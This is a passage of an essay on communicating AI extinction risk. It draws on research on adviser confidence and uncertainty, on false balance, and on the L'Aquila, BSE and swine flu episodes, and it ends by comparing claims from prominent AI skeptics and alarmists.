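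The table shows how far people moved from their first guess towards the adviser's answer, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it completely.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free after each photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The gap in the first row is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two gaps are too large for that. In the group that never learned whether the adviser had been right, advisers who were always wrong were as persuasive as advisers who were always right.

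Confidence also discouraged people from checking their advisers. In the group that could pay for information, 53% of those with an unsure adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. So people whose advisers were confident but always wrong had the most need to check them and little reason to suspect it.

When people had no information about accuracy, they gave confident advisers an average credibility rating of 3.54, well below the 4.41 they gave when they could see that the advisers were accurate. But they followed the advice just as closely. Someone who tells a pollster that she doesn't really trust technology executives may still worry less after hearing one of them say that there is no danger.

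Following confident advisers is partly reasonable. An adviser who is 30% sure is admitting that his answer is probably wrong, so it makes sense to follow him less closely than one who is 95% sure. If an adviser claims 95% without the evidence for it, the mistake is his, but his listeners can't correct for it unless somebody tells them how accurate his past answers were.

### How much trust a speaker loses by admitting doubt

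A skeptic who privately puts the risk at 0.5% might say "zero" in public because he thinks people ignore experts who hedge. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested that belief in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. The researchers separated how sure the adviser seems of himself from how certain he says the outcome is, which people tend to confuse.

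Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that in the baseball studies, an adviser who began "I am not sure, but I think" got worse ratings than one who simply said that the Chicago Cubs would win. But an adviser who gave the Cubs a 57% chance, or called them "more likely" to win, did at least as well as the one who said they would win. When participants had to choose between two advisers, most were inclined to pick one who gave uncertain advice. However, they disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably" to his forecast.

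In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had advisers give a range around their numerical forecasts. In all but one study, participants were at least somewhat more likely to prefer the adviser's forecast to their own when the adviser gave a range, although not every difference was statistically significant.

These results seem to contradict Price and Stone's, in which students preferred the overconfident adviser, perhaps because everybody knows a baseball game can go either way, so a forecaster who says "57%" sounds better informed than one who boasts that a team "will win". *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* offers some support for this explanation. Its experiments found that people who think reflectively saw moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones, but not when the situation seemed certain. (In Price and Stone's third experiment,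 however, the students who most enjoyed thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser, so it isn't clear which listeners are easiest to impress.) Forecasters also seemed more expert if they were surer of some predictions than of others. By that standard, a commentator makes himself less convincing by sounding equally certain about extinction, jobs and next year's chatbots.

A skeptic can therefore probably say, "I've studied this, and I put the risk below 1% this century." He would sound sure of himself without claiming that the outcome is certain. Someone giving a warning can do the same with an estimate of 10%.

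Speakers lose little trust by admitting uncertainty about facts if they quantify it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short news-style texts about subjects such as unemployment in Britain, tigers in India and migration. Some saw a single figure, some the figure with a range, and some the figure with a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

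The researchers reported the effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of answers within a group. At a *d* of 0.5, a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower one about 64% of the time. At 0.15, the figure is about 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and had no clear effect on trust in its source. The vaguer sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in its source by 0.21.

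They then tested this on 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, using a real article about unemployment. A third of the readers saw that the rate had risen to an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". These readers noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as readers who saw 3.9% alone. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same for COVID-19 figures in a survey experiment with 10,519 people. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in its source.

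Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration did not affect how they reacted to uncertainty in a migration figure. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, predicted that prior beliefs would matter once researchers considered whether the evidence agreed with them. They expected people to want certainty about evidence they agreed with, and to prefer an admission of doubt when they disagreed. Their two experiments, on vaccines and extreme weather, supported the prediction. If the same holds for AI, a skeptic who admits some doubt would lose a little trust among people who already think the danger is nonsense and gain some among people who are worried, whom he could hardly persuade without their trust.

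All these ranges described measurable facts, such as last month's unemployment rate. Nobody has that kind of data on extinction. An honest range might run from well under 1% to more than 20%, and no experiment here shows how people react to a range that wide. The vaguer wording that reduced trust the most, roughly "it could be higher or lower", is closer to what many careful people can say about AI. They may lose some trust by saying it, though the loss in these experiments was moderate.

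### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

Confident speakers lose credibility when listeners catch them in a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) showed this in two experiments with imaginary trials, both described in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007). In the first, 48 students read a transcript in which a witness was either absolutely sure of her testimony or admitted some doubt. In half the versions, she also got a detail wrong, saying that a thief had left a room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible than the doubtful one when the testimony had no error, but less credible when it did.

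The second experiment had 103 participants and two witnesses, one confident and one unsure, who contradicted each other about a car accident. Participants at first believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, participants found the unsure one more credible. The confident witness's mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it showed that this witness could be sure and wrong.

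These samples are small, but Sah and colleagues found the same pattern with many more people. When participants could see how their advisers had done, they rated those who were confident and wrong as the least credible. But advisers who were wrong all five times still moved people about halfway towards their answers, on average.

In November 2020, when few people knew how well the new COVID-19 vaccines worked, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half imagined an official confirming that a vaccine was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other half imagined hearing that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a better estimate, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions.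 Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the official equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated, so the official had gained nothing by sounding certain. Afterwards, trust fell in both groups, but further among those who had heard the certain version (*d* = 0.34). Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further, by a similar margin. Part of the difference may have come from accuracy rather than tone, because the bottom of the cautious version's range, 50%, was closer to the later figure of 40% than the certain version's 60% was.

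*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections could raise support for policies based on them, but if the projections were later reversed, that gain could shrink, and trust in science could even fall. Emphasising uncertainty also eroded trust in some contexts. Kreps and Kriner disagree with Batteux and colleagues about whether sounding certain helps a speaker at first, but both groups found that it may hurt the speaker when the evidence changes.

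An overconfident statement may damage trust in more than the speaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of this group felt that key information was missing, including information about uncertainties. People are not very good at explaining why they changed their minds, and there was no comparison group, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments. But it suggests how a confident claim about AI that turns out to be wrong, whether it dismissed the risk or predicted catastrophe, could make people distrust researchers who never agreed with it.

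Hedging doesn't always protect a speaker from blame. Batteux and colleagues cite a study in which people who learned of a terrorist attack blamed forecasters less if the forecasters had expressed uncertainty. But they also cite research on geological forecasts that found no sign of this effect after an unlikely event. Hubinger can't count on listeners remembering in 2036 that "more than 10%" left survival more likely than not.

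### Two experts with equal time

Television producers who want to be fair about AI may invite one guest who expects doom and another who thinks the idea is ridiculous. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested how pairing opposing views affects people's sense of what experts think. His first three experiments recruited 796 Americans, who saw how many critics had given a film a good, mixed or bad review and then estimated its overall score. Some also read a line each from the best and worst reviews.

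Those two quotations made participants worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. The effect was modest in the first two experiments (*d* = 0.29 and 0.35) and larger in the third (0.59), in which participants had to rate each quotation and so couldn't skip it. Participants could see the exact counts and knew that one quotation came from each extreme.

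Koehler's last experiment used real answers from a panel of leading economists. Each of 402 participants saw one statement and the share of the panel that agreed with it. For example, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules on cars' fuel economy, and 2% disagreed. Participants who also read a comment from each side thought the economists agreed less, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the questions that divided the economists, the paired comments made little difference.

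Experts are far less united on AI extinction than a 93% to 2% split, so a debate between two guests misrepresents their views less than it would on climate change. But it can still mislead if one guest puts the risk at zero and the other says doom is nearly certain, because most researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave answers between the two. Koehler offers, as one possible explanation for his results, that two opposed comments pull people's estimates towards the midpoint. Here the midpoint is about 50%, five times the survey's median. If that explanation is right, a debate that includes the most dismissive skeptic could leave viewers more worried than most researchers are.

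Inviting two moderate guests wouldn't entirely solve the problem. In one of the film experiments, participants who read two typical reviews instead of extreme ones thought the critics agreed more than participants who saw only the counts did. A producer could do better by telling viewers more than once how many experts hold each view.

### Experiments on messages about AI

None of this research was about AI extinction, and researchers have barely begun to test messages about it. An ideal experiment would randomly assign people to receive a warning, a reassurance or no message, with equally famous speakers who sound equally confident. There is no known experiment of this kind. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about AI's benefits come close to a reassurance, but telling people that AI will help doctors is different from telling them that it won't kill them.

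The Harvard event in March 2026 comes closest to testing the effect of a confident warning. Soares presented the case in his book for about 13 minutes, answered a moderator's questions and counterarguments for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after it. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

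Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. After about an hour, the newcomers were also surer of their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

That fits the idea that people who can't judge an argument rely more on the speaker. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the newcomers heard good arguments for the first time and the experts already knew them. The study can't distinguish between the two. It had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and some people may have given the answer they thought the people around them wanted to hear. Soares was also one of the study's two authors. Nobody has run the same survey after a talk by LeCun or Pinker, so it is unknown whether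 an hour of reassurance would move newcomers as far in the other direction.

### A reassurance that nobody can correct in time

Much of the earlier research should carry over to AI. People who hear a confident claim about extinction can't check it, and like Sah and colleagues' participants, they know that the speaker knows more than they do. In the first study, the researchers told participants that the adviser had seen a full-body picture. But those participants were mostly students playing for lottery tickets, and they met their adviser once. People who follow the AI debate have heard several famous men contradict one another for years, and many already have a favourite, which could weaken the effect of any single confident statement. The experiments also used probabilities such as 57% and 95%, so they can't show whether listeners distinguish "zero" from "half a percent".

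The biggest difference is what happens after a mistake. The witness in Tenney and colleagues' trial lost credibility because jurors found out that she was wrong and could still change their verdict. An airline that wrongly calls its planes safe loses passengers after the first crash. If a speaker wrongly says that AI will never cause extinction, nobody will survive to lose trust in him. A permanent loss of control might leave survivors, but their distrust would come too late to help. On this claim, his listeners are always in the same position as the group that never learned how accurate the adviser was. Confidence was most persuasive in that group, and accuracy didn't matter.

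Unlike a confident reassurance, a confident warning with a date can be proven wrong while people are alive to notice. If someone says that AI will certainly kill everybody by 2030 and it doesn't, listeners will know in 2031 that the prediction failed. Two speakers could be equally overconfident, one about doom by a certain date and the other about safety, and as the years passed, listeners would see only the first one fail. They would come to trust the reassuring speaker more, whether or not he had better reasons. A warning with no date, like an open-ended reassurance, can't be proven wrong as long as people survive.

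Listeners do get some feedback, because people who make claims about extinction usually make smaller claims too. LeCun's prediction about the object on the table and Hinton's about radiologists both failed within five years. Neither failure shows who is right about extinction, but each is evidence of how often the speaker is wrong when he sounds sure, just as the witness's mistake about her morning was. Few people will look up old predictions, especially when the speaker seems certain, but a reporter who quotes either man could add his in one sentence. Readers would then be like Sah and colleagues' first group, who were given the adviser's record and for whom his confidence made little difference.

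## The costs of false reassurance and false alarm

An unchecked claim about a danger does the most harm when it is wrong and people act on it. *False reassurance* is telling people that a danger is absent or negligible when it is not, and a *false alarm* is telling them that a danger is serious when it is not. Nobody can yet prove that anyone is making either mistake about AI. But governments have made similar mistakes about earthquakes and disease, and courts and inquiries have examined some of them closely.

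### What the courts punished at L'Aquila

In early 2009 a swarm of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a town in central Italy. At the end of March, Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who claimed to predict earthquakes from radon gas, frightened people in nearby Sulmona by warning of a large earthquake that never came. On 30 March a stronger tremor, of magnitude 4.1, hit L'Aquila. Guido Bertolaso, who ran Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, a panel of experts, for the next day.

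Before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, recorded a television interview. He said scientists had told him there was no danger, because the small tremors were steadily releasing energy. When the interviewer suggested a glass of wine, he recommended a Montepulciano. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, most experts say his explanation was false. The commission's main conclusion was that a major earthquake was unlikely but nobody could rule it out.

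In the early hours of 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people. Many families in L'Aquila used to leave their houses after a tremor and wait outside. A small foreshock struck that night, and prosecutors argued that 29 of the dead had stayed indoors because of what they had heard from the experts. They charged De Bernardinis and the six other experts at the meeting with manslaughter.

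Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven in October 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had asked for. Scientists around the world protested. The prosecution never accused the seven of failing to predict an earthquake, although Mackinnon (2014) described the case that way and many people still think Italy convicted seismologists for that. Billi stressed that he faulted them for not analysing the threat properly (Science Chronicle, 2016). He also blamed them for ignoring a 1995 paper's claim that a major earthquake at L'Aquila was certain by 2015. That complaint was weak because, even if the paper was right, about 300 weeks remained, so the chance of an earthquake in any particular week was only about one in 300.

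Billi's other charge was more serious. According to Physics World's *L’Aquila verdict quashed*, he held that the seven had knowingly taken part in a "media operation" ordered by Bertolaso. In a wiretapped call, Bertolaso had described the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public. (A court acquitted him in a separate trial in 2016.)

In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six other experts. It convicted De Bernardinis over 13 of the 29 deaths, cleared him over the other 16, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The judges said his was the only case in which anyone could prove a link between an expert's words and what some of the victims did, according to The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*. Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals and the conviction a year later, Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports.

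In the end the courts punished one official for giving people a false reason to feel safe, and only over the deaths they could connect to it. They did not punish anyone for failing to predict the earthquake or for thinking it unlikely. The courts' test is much narrower than the test for honest public speech, because someone can mislead a whole town without causing a death that a court can trace to him. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World that the outcome seemed right, but she didn't think it vindicated the way seismologists communicate. "A technically correct prediction that is not used correctly is not a good prediction," she said.

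De Bernardinis could have been honest about the risk without evacuating the town. Thomas van Stiphout and colleagues calculated in 2010 that mass evacuation during such a swarm is rarely worth its cost, and that precautions should concentrate on the weakest buildings on the poorest soil. De Bernardinis could have said that a large earthquake was unlikely, that the tremors had not made it any less likely, and that people who usually went outside after a tremor should keep doing so. Giuliani had frightened people without good evidence, and De Bernardinis tried to calm them with claims that were no better supported.

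### British beef

In the mid-1980s British cattle began to die of BSE, or mad cow disease, which destroys the brain. In 1989 a government working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged that the risk to people was remote. It also warned that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong, but ministers mostly repeated the reassurance.

In May 1990 vets announced that a pet cat had died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE might pass between species. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, insisted that beef was safe and offered a burger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the cameras. In December 1995 Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, said there was "no conceivable risk" from eating beef. The following March he told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and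 that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led a public inquiry that reported in October 2000. He found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed the risk was remote. But that belief made them preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and he concluded that their "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". When the news came in 1996, the public felt betrayed and became less willing to believe what the government told them about risk. Their distrust had some basis, since "the public were never told that scientists' appraisal of that risk had changed", according to the inquiry's report, quoted in The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy*.

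The fear of causing alarm also weakened the response to the disease. Because the government kept new findings to itself, outside scientists who might have helped didn't hear about them. Phillips found that even the people who had to enforce the precautions, for instance by keeping the riskiest parts of cattle out of food, had not heard clearly that human lives might depend on them. If an AI company tells its staff that catastrophe is nonsense, they may run its safety tests with the same lack of urgency.

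Some fears about BSE turned out to be greatly exaggerated. In 2000 Azra Ghani and colleagues calculated that there could eventually be between 63 and 136,000 human cases, and the actual number has stayed near the bottom of that range. Someone who had confidently predicted 100,000 deaths would have missed the true number by far more than Dorrell did, but Dorrell had ruled out any deaths on evidence that couldn't support that conclusion.

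### The pandemic that never came

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. One refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight march and died. Government scientists found that he and three others had swine flu, a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed some 20 million people. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains that tests showed the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. Nobody under 50 had antibodies to it.

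Officials had to decide quickly because of how flu vaccine was made. Manufacturers grew it in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished the next winter's supply and would soon slaughter the roosters. After that, they would be unable to make more vaccine for months. A memo to the health secretary argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed to offer the vaccine to everyone in the country, at a budgeted cost of $137 million.

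About 45 million people had the injection in ten weeks that autumn, but swine flu did not spread. Doctors noticed more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse people and occasionally kills them. Later studies put the excess at roughly one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all. Officials suspended the programme in December, which also halted the only vaccine against the ordinary flu then going round, because it came mixed with the swine flu vaccine. After ordinary flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in January, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, released the mixture for people at high risk.

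Califano also dismissed David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control. Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still thought it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They were defending their own work, but their view is reasonable. Their committee had called a pandemic "a possibility", which was true even though none came.

Others were less careful. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's leading flu specialists, wrote in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, based on just three dates, 1946, 1957 and 1968. *The Swine Flu Affair*, the study Califano commissioned from Neustadt and Fineberg, lists the specialists' overconfidence "in theories spun from meagre evidence" among the main features of the affair. Neustadt and Fineberg also thought that officials had decided more than they needed to, too early. The roosters made it urgent to produce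 the vaccine, but not to inject it, and one member of the advisory committee had wanted to store it until the virus spread.

These three cases can't show whether officials are more often too reassuring or too alarming. People remember them because they went badly. Most swarms of small earthquakes end without a disaster, and when they do, no court investigates the officials who told people to stay calm.

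### How much evidence a claim needs

The memo about unnecessary spending and unnecessary death relied on an idea that philosophers call *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. The American philosopher Richard Rudner set out the idea in 1953. No amount of evidence makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Los Alamos physicists had needed to be of their calculation before the first atomic test.

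The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. Rudner had anticipated this answer, pointing out that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the claim that the probability is 5%.

Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that such choices come up long before anyone announces a result. Between 1978 and 1990, three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of tumours. Pathologists have to decide whether a doubtful patch of cells counts as cancer. Counting too few tumours may expose people to a poison, and counting too many may burden industry with needless rules. Douglas thinks scientists may consider these consequences when deciding how much evidence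 is enough. But they must not treat the consequences as evidence, because a factory owner's losses don't make a patch of cells any less likely to be cancer.

If people rely on the claim that AI will never cause extinction and it is wrong, everybody could die, so the claim needs extremely good evidence. The claim that governments should stop AI development by force also needs a lot of evidence, because acting on it by mistake could lead to conflict and the loss of valuable technology. The claim that companies should let outsiders test their most capable models needs much less, since a mistake would mostly waste some money and time. The burden of proof therefore depends on what skeptics and the people giving warnings are each asking others to do, and doesn't fall on either group by default.

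### When a precaution pays

Any precaution, including the museum's sprinklers, is worth taking when the probability of the loss is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Real decisions usually offer more than one precaution, as with swine flu. The figures below are invented but roughly to scale.

Suppose a pandemic would do $10 billion of damage. Making the vaccine costs $100 million, and injecting everyone costs another $100 million, including the harm from side effects. Vaccinating everyone immediately would prevent half the damage, or $5 billion. Storing the vaccine and injecting it only if the virus spreads would prevent $4 billion, because some people would fall ill before they were vaccinated.

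Vaccinating at once is better than doing nothing if the chance of a pandemic is above 200 ÷ 5,000, or 4%. Storing the vaccine costs $100 million now and another $100 million only if a pandemic comes, so it is better than doing nothing if the chance is above 100 ÷ 3,900, or about 2.6%. Vaccinating at once is the best choice only if the chance is above about 9%. The table gives the expected saving, in millions of dollars, compared with doing nothing.

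| Chance of a pandemic | Store the vaccine | Vaccinate at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −61 | −150 |
| 5% | 95 | 50 |
| 20% | 680 | 800 |

An official who hears only the word "possibility" can't tell which choice is best, because the word covers every row of the table. Knowing that the chance was between 3% and 8% would be enough, even without an exact figure.

The same calculation works for AI, with lives in place of dollars. Suppose a one-year delay to superintelligence means two million people die of diseases that AI would have cured. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 2 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.025 percentage points. A skeptic who puts the total risk at 0.1% should therefore favour the delay if he thinks it would remove more than a quarter of that risk. His low estimate of the risk isn't enough by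 itself to justify opposing the delay, but he can still oppose it if he thinks it would do little good or would help less careful developers catch up.

### Objections to weighing the costs this way

Slowing AI could lead to far more than two million deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and some enthusiasts think that superintelligence would cure nearly everything, including old age. If a year's delay led to all 60 million deaths, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it caused. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% should then reject the delay, because even eliminating the risk wouldn't make up for those deaths, while someone who puts it at 10% might accept it. This is a good objection to long delays, and it would be a mistake to assume that caution does no harm. But the objection relies on a very optimistic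 estimate of what AI can do for medicine, which needs evidence as much as any forecast of catastrophe does.

Another objection is that a large enough loss can justify almost anything. In a story by Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can promise a fortune so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. Similarly, if we counted everyone who might live over the next billion years as part of the loss from extinction, even a one-in-a-trillion risk would seem to justify stopping AI.

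Nobody has a fully satisfying answer to the mugger, and it's reasonable to distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an astronomical number. But the calculation about the year's delay ignored future generations, and many researchers' estimates of the risk still easily exceed the threshold it gave. The objection only helps a skeptic who can show that the probability is tiny. It also applies to both sides, because slowing AI might have a tiny chance of causing extinction too, for instance by leaving people without a cure for some future plague.

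Repeated false alarms may also make people stop listening. There is some evidence of this for tornadoes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. People seem to respond differently to hurricane warnings. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed people in the Carolinas after an unnecessary evacuation in 1996 and found that it had little effect on whether people left for the next storm.

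The lasting effect of the swine flu campaign is uncertain too. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* blames it for "an enduring public backlash" against flu vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg, who studied the campaign two years later, thought its effect on the general public was probably small and might have been good, because millions had heard of flu shots for the first time, but they said nobody had good information. People who warn about AI should still take the tornado study seriously, especially if they are tempted to name an early date they don't really believe. Reassurance can also damage trust, as it did for the government over BSE.

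### Whether talk of doom hurts people

LeCun and Huang both say predictions of doom do harm even if no disaster comes. If they are right, any comparison of false reassurance with false alarm should count that harm among the effects of an alarm.

In *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, Angelo (2026) quotes LeCun's full remark about depressed high school students. LeCun said that they were "a small proportion" and that they had read about lost jobs as well as extinction. That is quite believable, but LeCun cites no study, and Angelo says that no research is available on how warnings about jobs affect these students. Angelo mentions a Gallup poll in which 31% of Americans aged 14 to 29 were anxious or angry about AI, up from 22% a year earlier. The poll didn't measure depression, and it can't separate fear of extinction from fear of unemployment or dislike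 of the technology.

Huang told Ezra Klein that the predictions "are hurtful" and that alarmists shouldn't assume they are doing good. According to Scribner, Huang's reason is that young people might not go to college if they expect AI to take their jobs. That would be a real harm, but it would come from warnings about jobs, which people can make without believing in extinction. Scribner's article mentions no evidence of this harm.

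Research on climate anxiety makes LeCun's claim more plausible. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. About 45% said their feelings about climate change made their daily lives worse. But those who were more distressed also tended to think their governments were failing to act or dismissing their worries. The survey can't establish causation, but it gives little reason to think that telling worried young people their fears are nonsense would make them feel better.

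By Douglas's rule, the misery a warning causes may be a reason to want better evidence before giving it, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false, since accurate warnings make people miserable too. LeCun also advises students to go to college anyway. That advice is good even without a promise of safety, because a student who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction still has a 90% chance of needing an education.

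### Reassurance as a kindness

A skeptic who thinks the risk is about 1% might say "zero" to avoid frightening people. Doctors used to hide cancer diagnoses for similar reasons. They mostly stopped, partly because patients who don't know they are ill can't make sensible decisions about the time they have. The public also has decisions to make about AI, such as how to vote or whether to work at an AI company. Officials also tend to overestimate how badly the public will take bad news. In a 2002 review of disaster research, the sociologist Lee Clarke found that people in disasters rarely panic.

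Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, made a more sophisticated argument against full candour in a 2018 paper. He argued that scientists can mislead people by being completely open, because most people have a mistaken picture of how science works. One of his examples is the 2009 theft of thousands of emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. The emails showed scientists making judgement calls and being rude about their critics, as scientists often do. Readers who thought proper science involved neither concluded that the researchers were frauds, although several inquiries found no fraud. Those readers had learned true facts about the researchers but ended up with a less accurate view of the climate.

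This could justify some reassuring simplifications. If a researcher has solid grounds for putting the chance that a 2023 chatbot kills everyone at less than one in a billion, "I can't rule it out" might leave a listener more frightened than she should be. "That chatbot won't kill everyone" would give her a more accurate idea of the risk. But this justification holds only if the claim is well established and brings the listener closer to the truth. "AI will never cause extinction" isn't well established, and someone who believes it will be badly misinformed about what researchers think. De Bernardinis couldn't have defended his reassurance this way either, because his explanation of the tremors was false.

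If John's argument excused a reassuring overstatement, it would also excuse an alarming one. Suppose a researcher believes the risk is 5% and has noticed that people hear "5%" as "it won't happen". She might say 20% so that they worry as much as she thinks they should. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this temptation in 1989. He said scientists who want to win public support feel pressure to offer scary scenarios and say little about their doubts, and that each has to find a balance between being effective and being honest. He added, "I hope that means being both."

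Neither speaker can know how a given listener will interpret the number. Some people will take it literally, including officials who have to act on it. In the vaccine example, an official who hears the real estimate of 5% will store the vaccine. If he hears 20%, he will vaccinate the whole country, and if he hears zero, he won't order any vaccine.

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed testing deceptions that seem well meant by asking whether you could defend them openly to the people you deceived. The researcher who said 20% would have to tell people that she didn't trust them to worry enough about 5%, and the skeptic who said zero would have to say that he didn't trust them to stay calm about 1%. Dorrell faced something like this test over his claim about beef, although he seems to have believed it. In October 2000 he admitted on the radio that he had made a mistake, as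 BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reports.

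## Whether both sides are held to the same standard

Stephen Dorrell had to answer for saying there was "no conceivable risk" because people fell ill and others survived to question him. A claim about extinction may never be tested that way, so critics and reporters have to check it when someone makes it. Like most people, they check an opponent's claims harder than a friend's.

Asking both sides the same five questions helps guard against a double standard. Does the speaker say which outcome he means, which kind of AI, and by when? Is he only as sure as his evidence allows? Does he tell listeners that informed people disagree? Does he mention what he stands to gain? Does he say what would change his mind? A speaker could sincerely believe what he says and still fail all five.

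### Three pairs of claims

Huang and Coxon both meet the scope criterion because they talked about the same outcome and the same deadline. Huang said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, and Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Huang's estimate of zero is more confident than anyone's evidence allows, even for four years. Coxon is harder to judge because he was mostly reporting what his colleagues think. That report is well supported, since Hubinger confirmed it within a day and Marcus notes that OpenAI's chief scientist said something similar. But the word "could" commits Coxon to very little, because something with a one-in-a-million chance could happen too. He also wrote, in a post that Prospect quotes, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." That is an unqualified claim about the present, and it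 is hard to reconcile with his remark to CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now.

Neither man discloses disagreement well. "The people building AI" sounds like it means everyone who builds AI, but LeCun builds AI too and disagrees. Huang acknowledges that others disagree, but only to question their motives.

Coxon does better on financial interests, because he resigned before his Anthropic shares began to vest. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?*, a scornful essay about the warnings, questioned whether he had given away the money he made there. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. Huang's quoted remarks don't mention that a slowdown could reduce Nvidia's sales, but Hong pointed this out. Huang was hardly hiding the connection, since most viewers presumably knew what Nvidia sells.

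LeCun told *Fortune* that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, but didn't specify a date or a kind of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares are much clearer about scope. They write in their book that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI. They give no date and don't claim that someone will certainly build it.

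Their claim, though, is the most overconfident of the six. They are practically certain about an event without precedent, and their argument is long, so every step would have to be almost certain too. LeCun's remark describes only his own state of mind, so it is too vague to grade. He has made stronger ones, such as "complete B.S."

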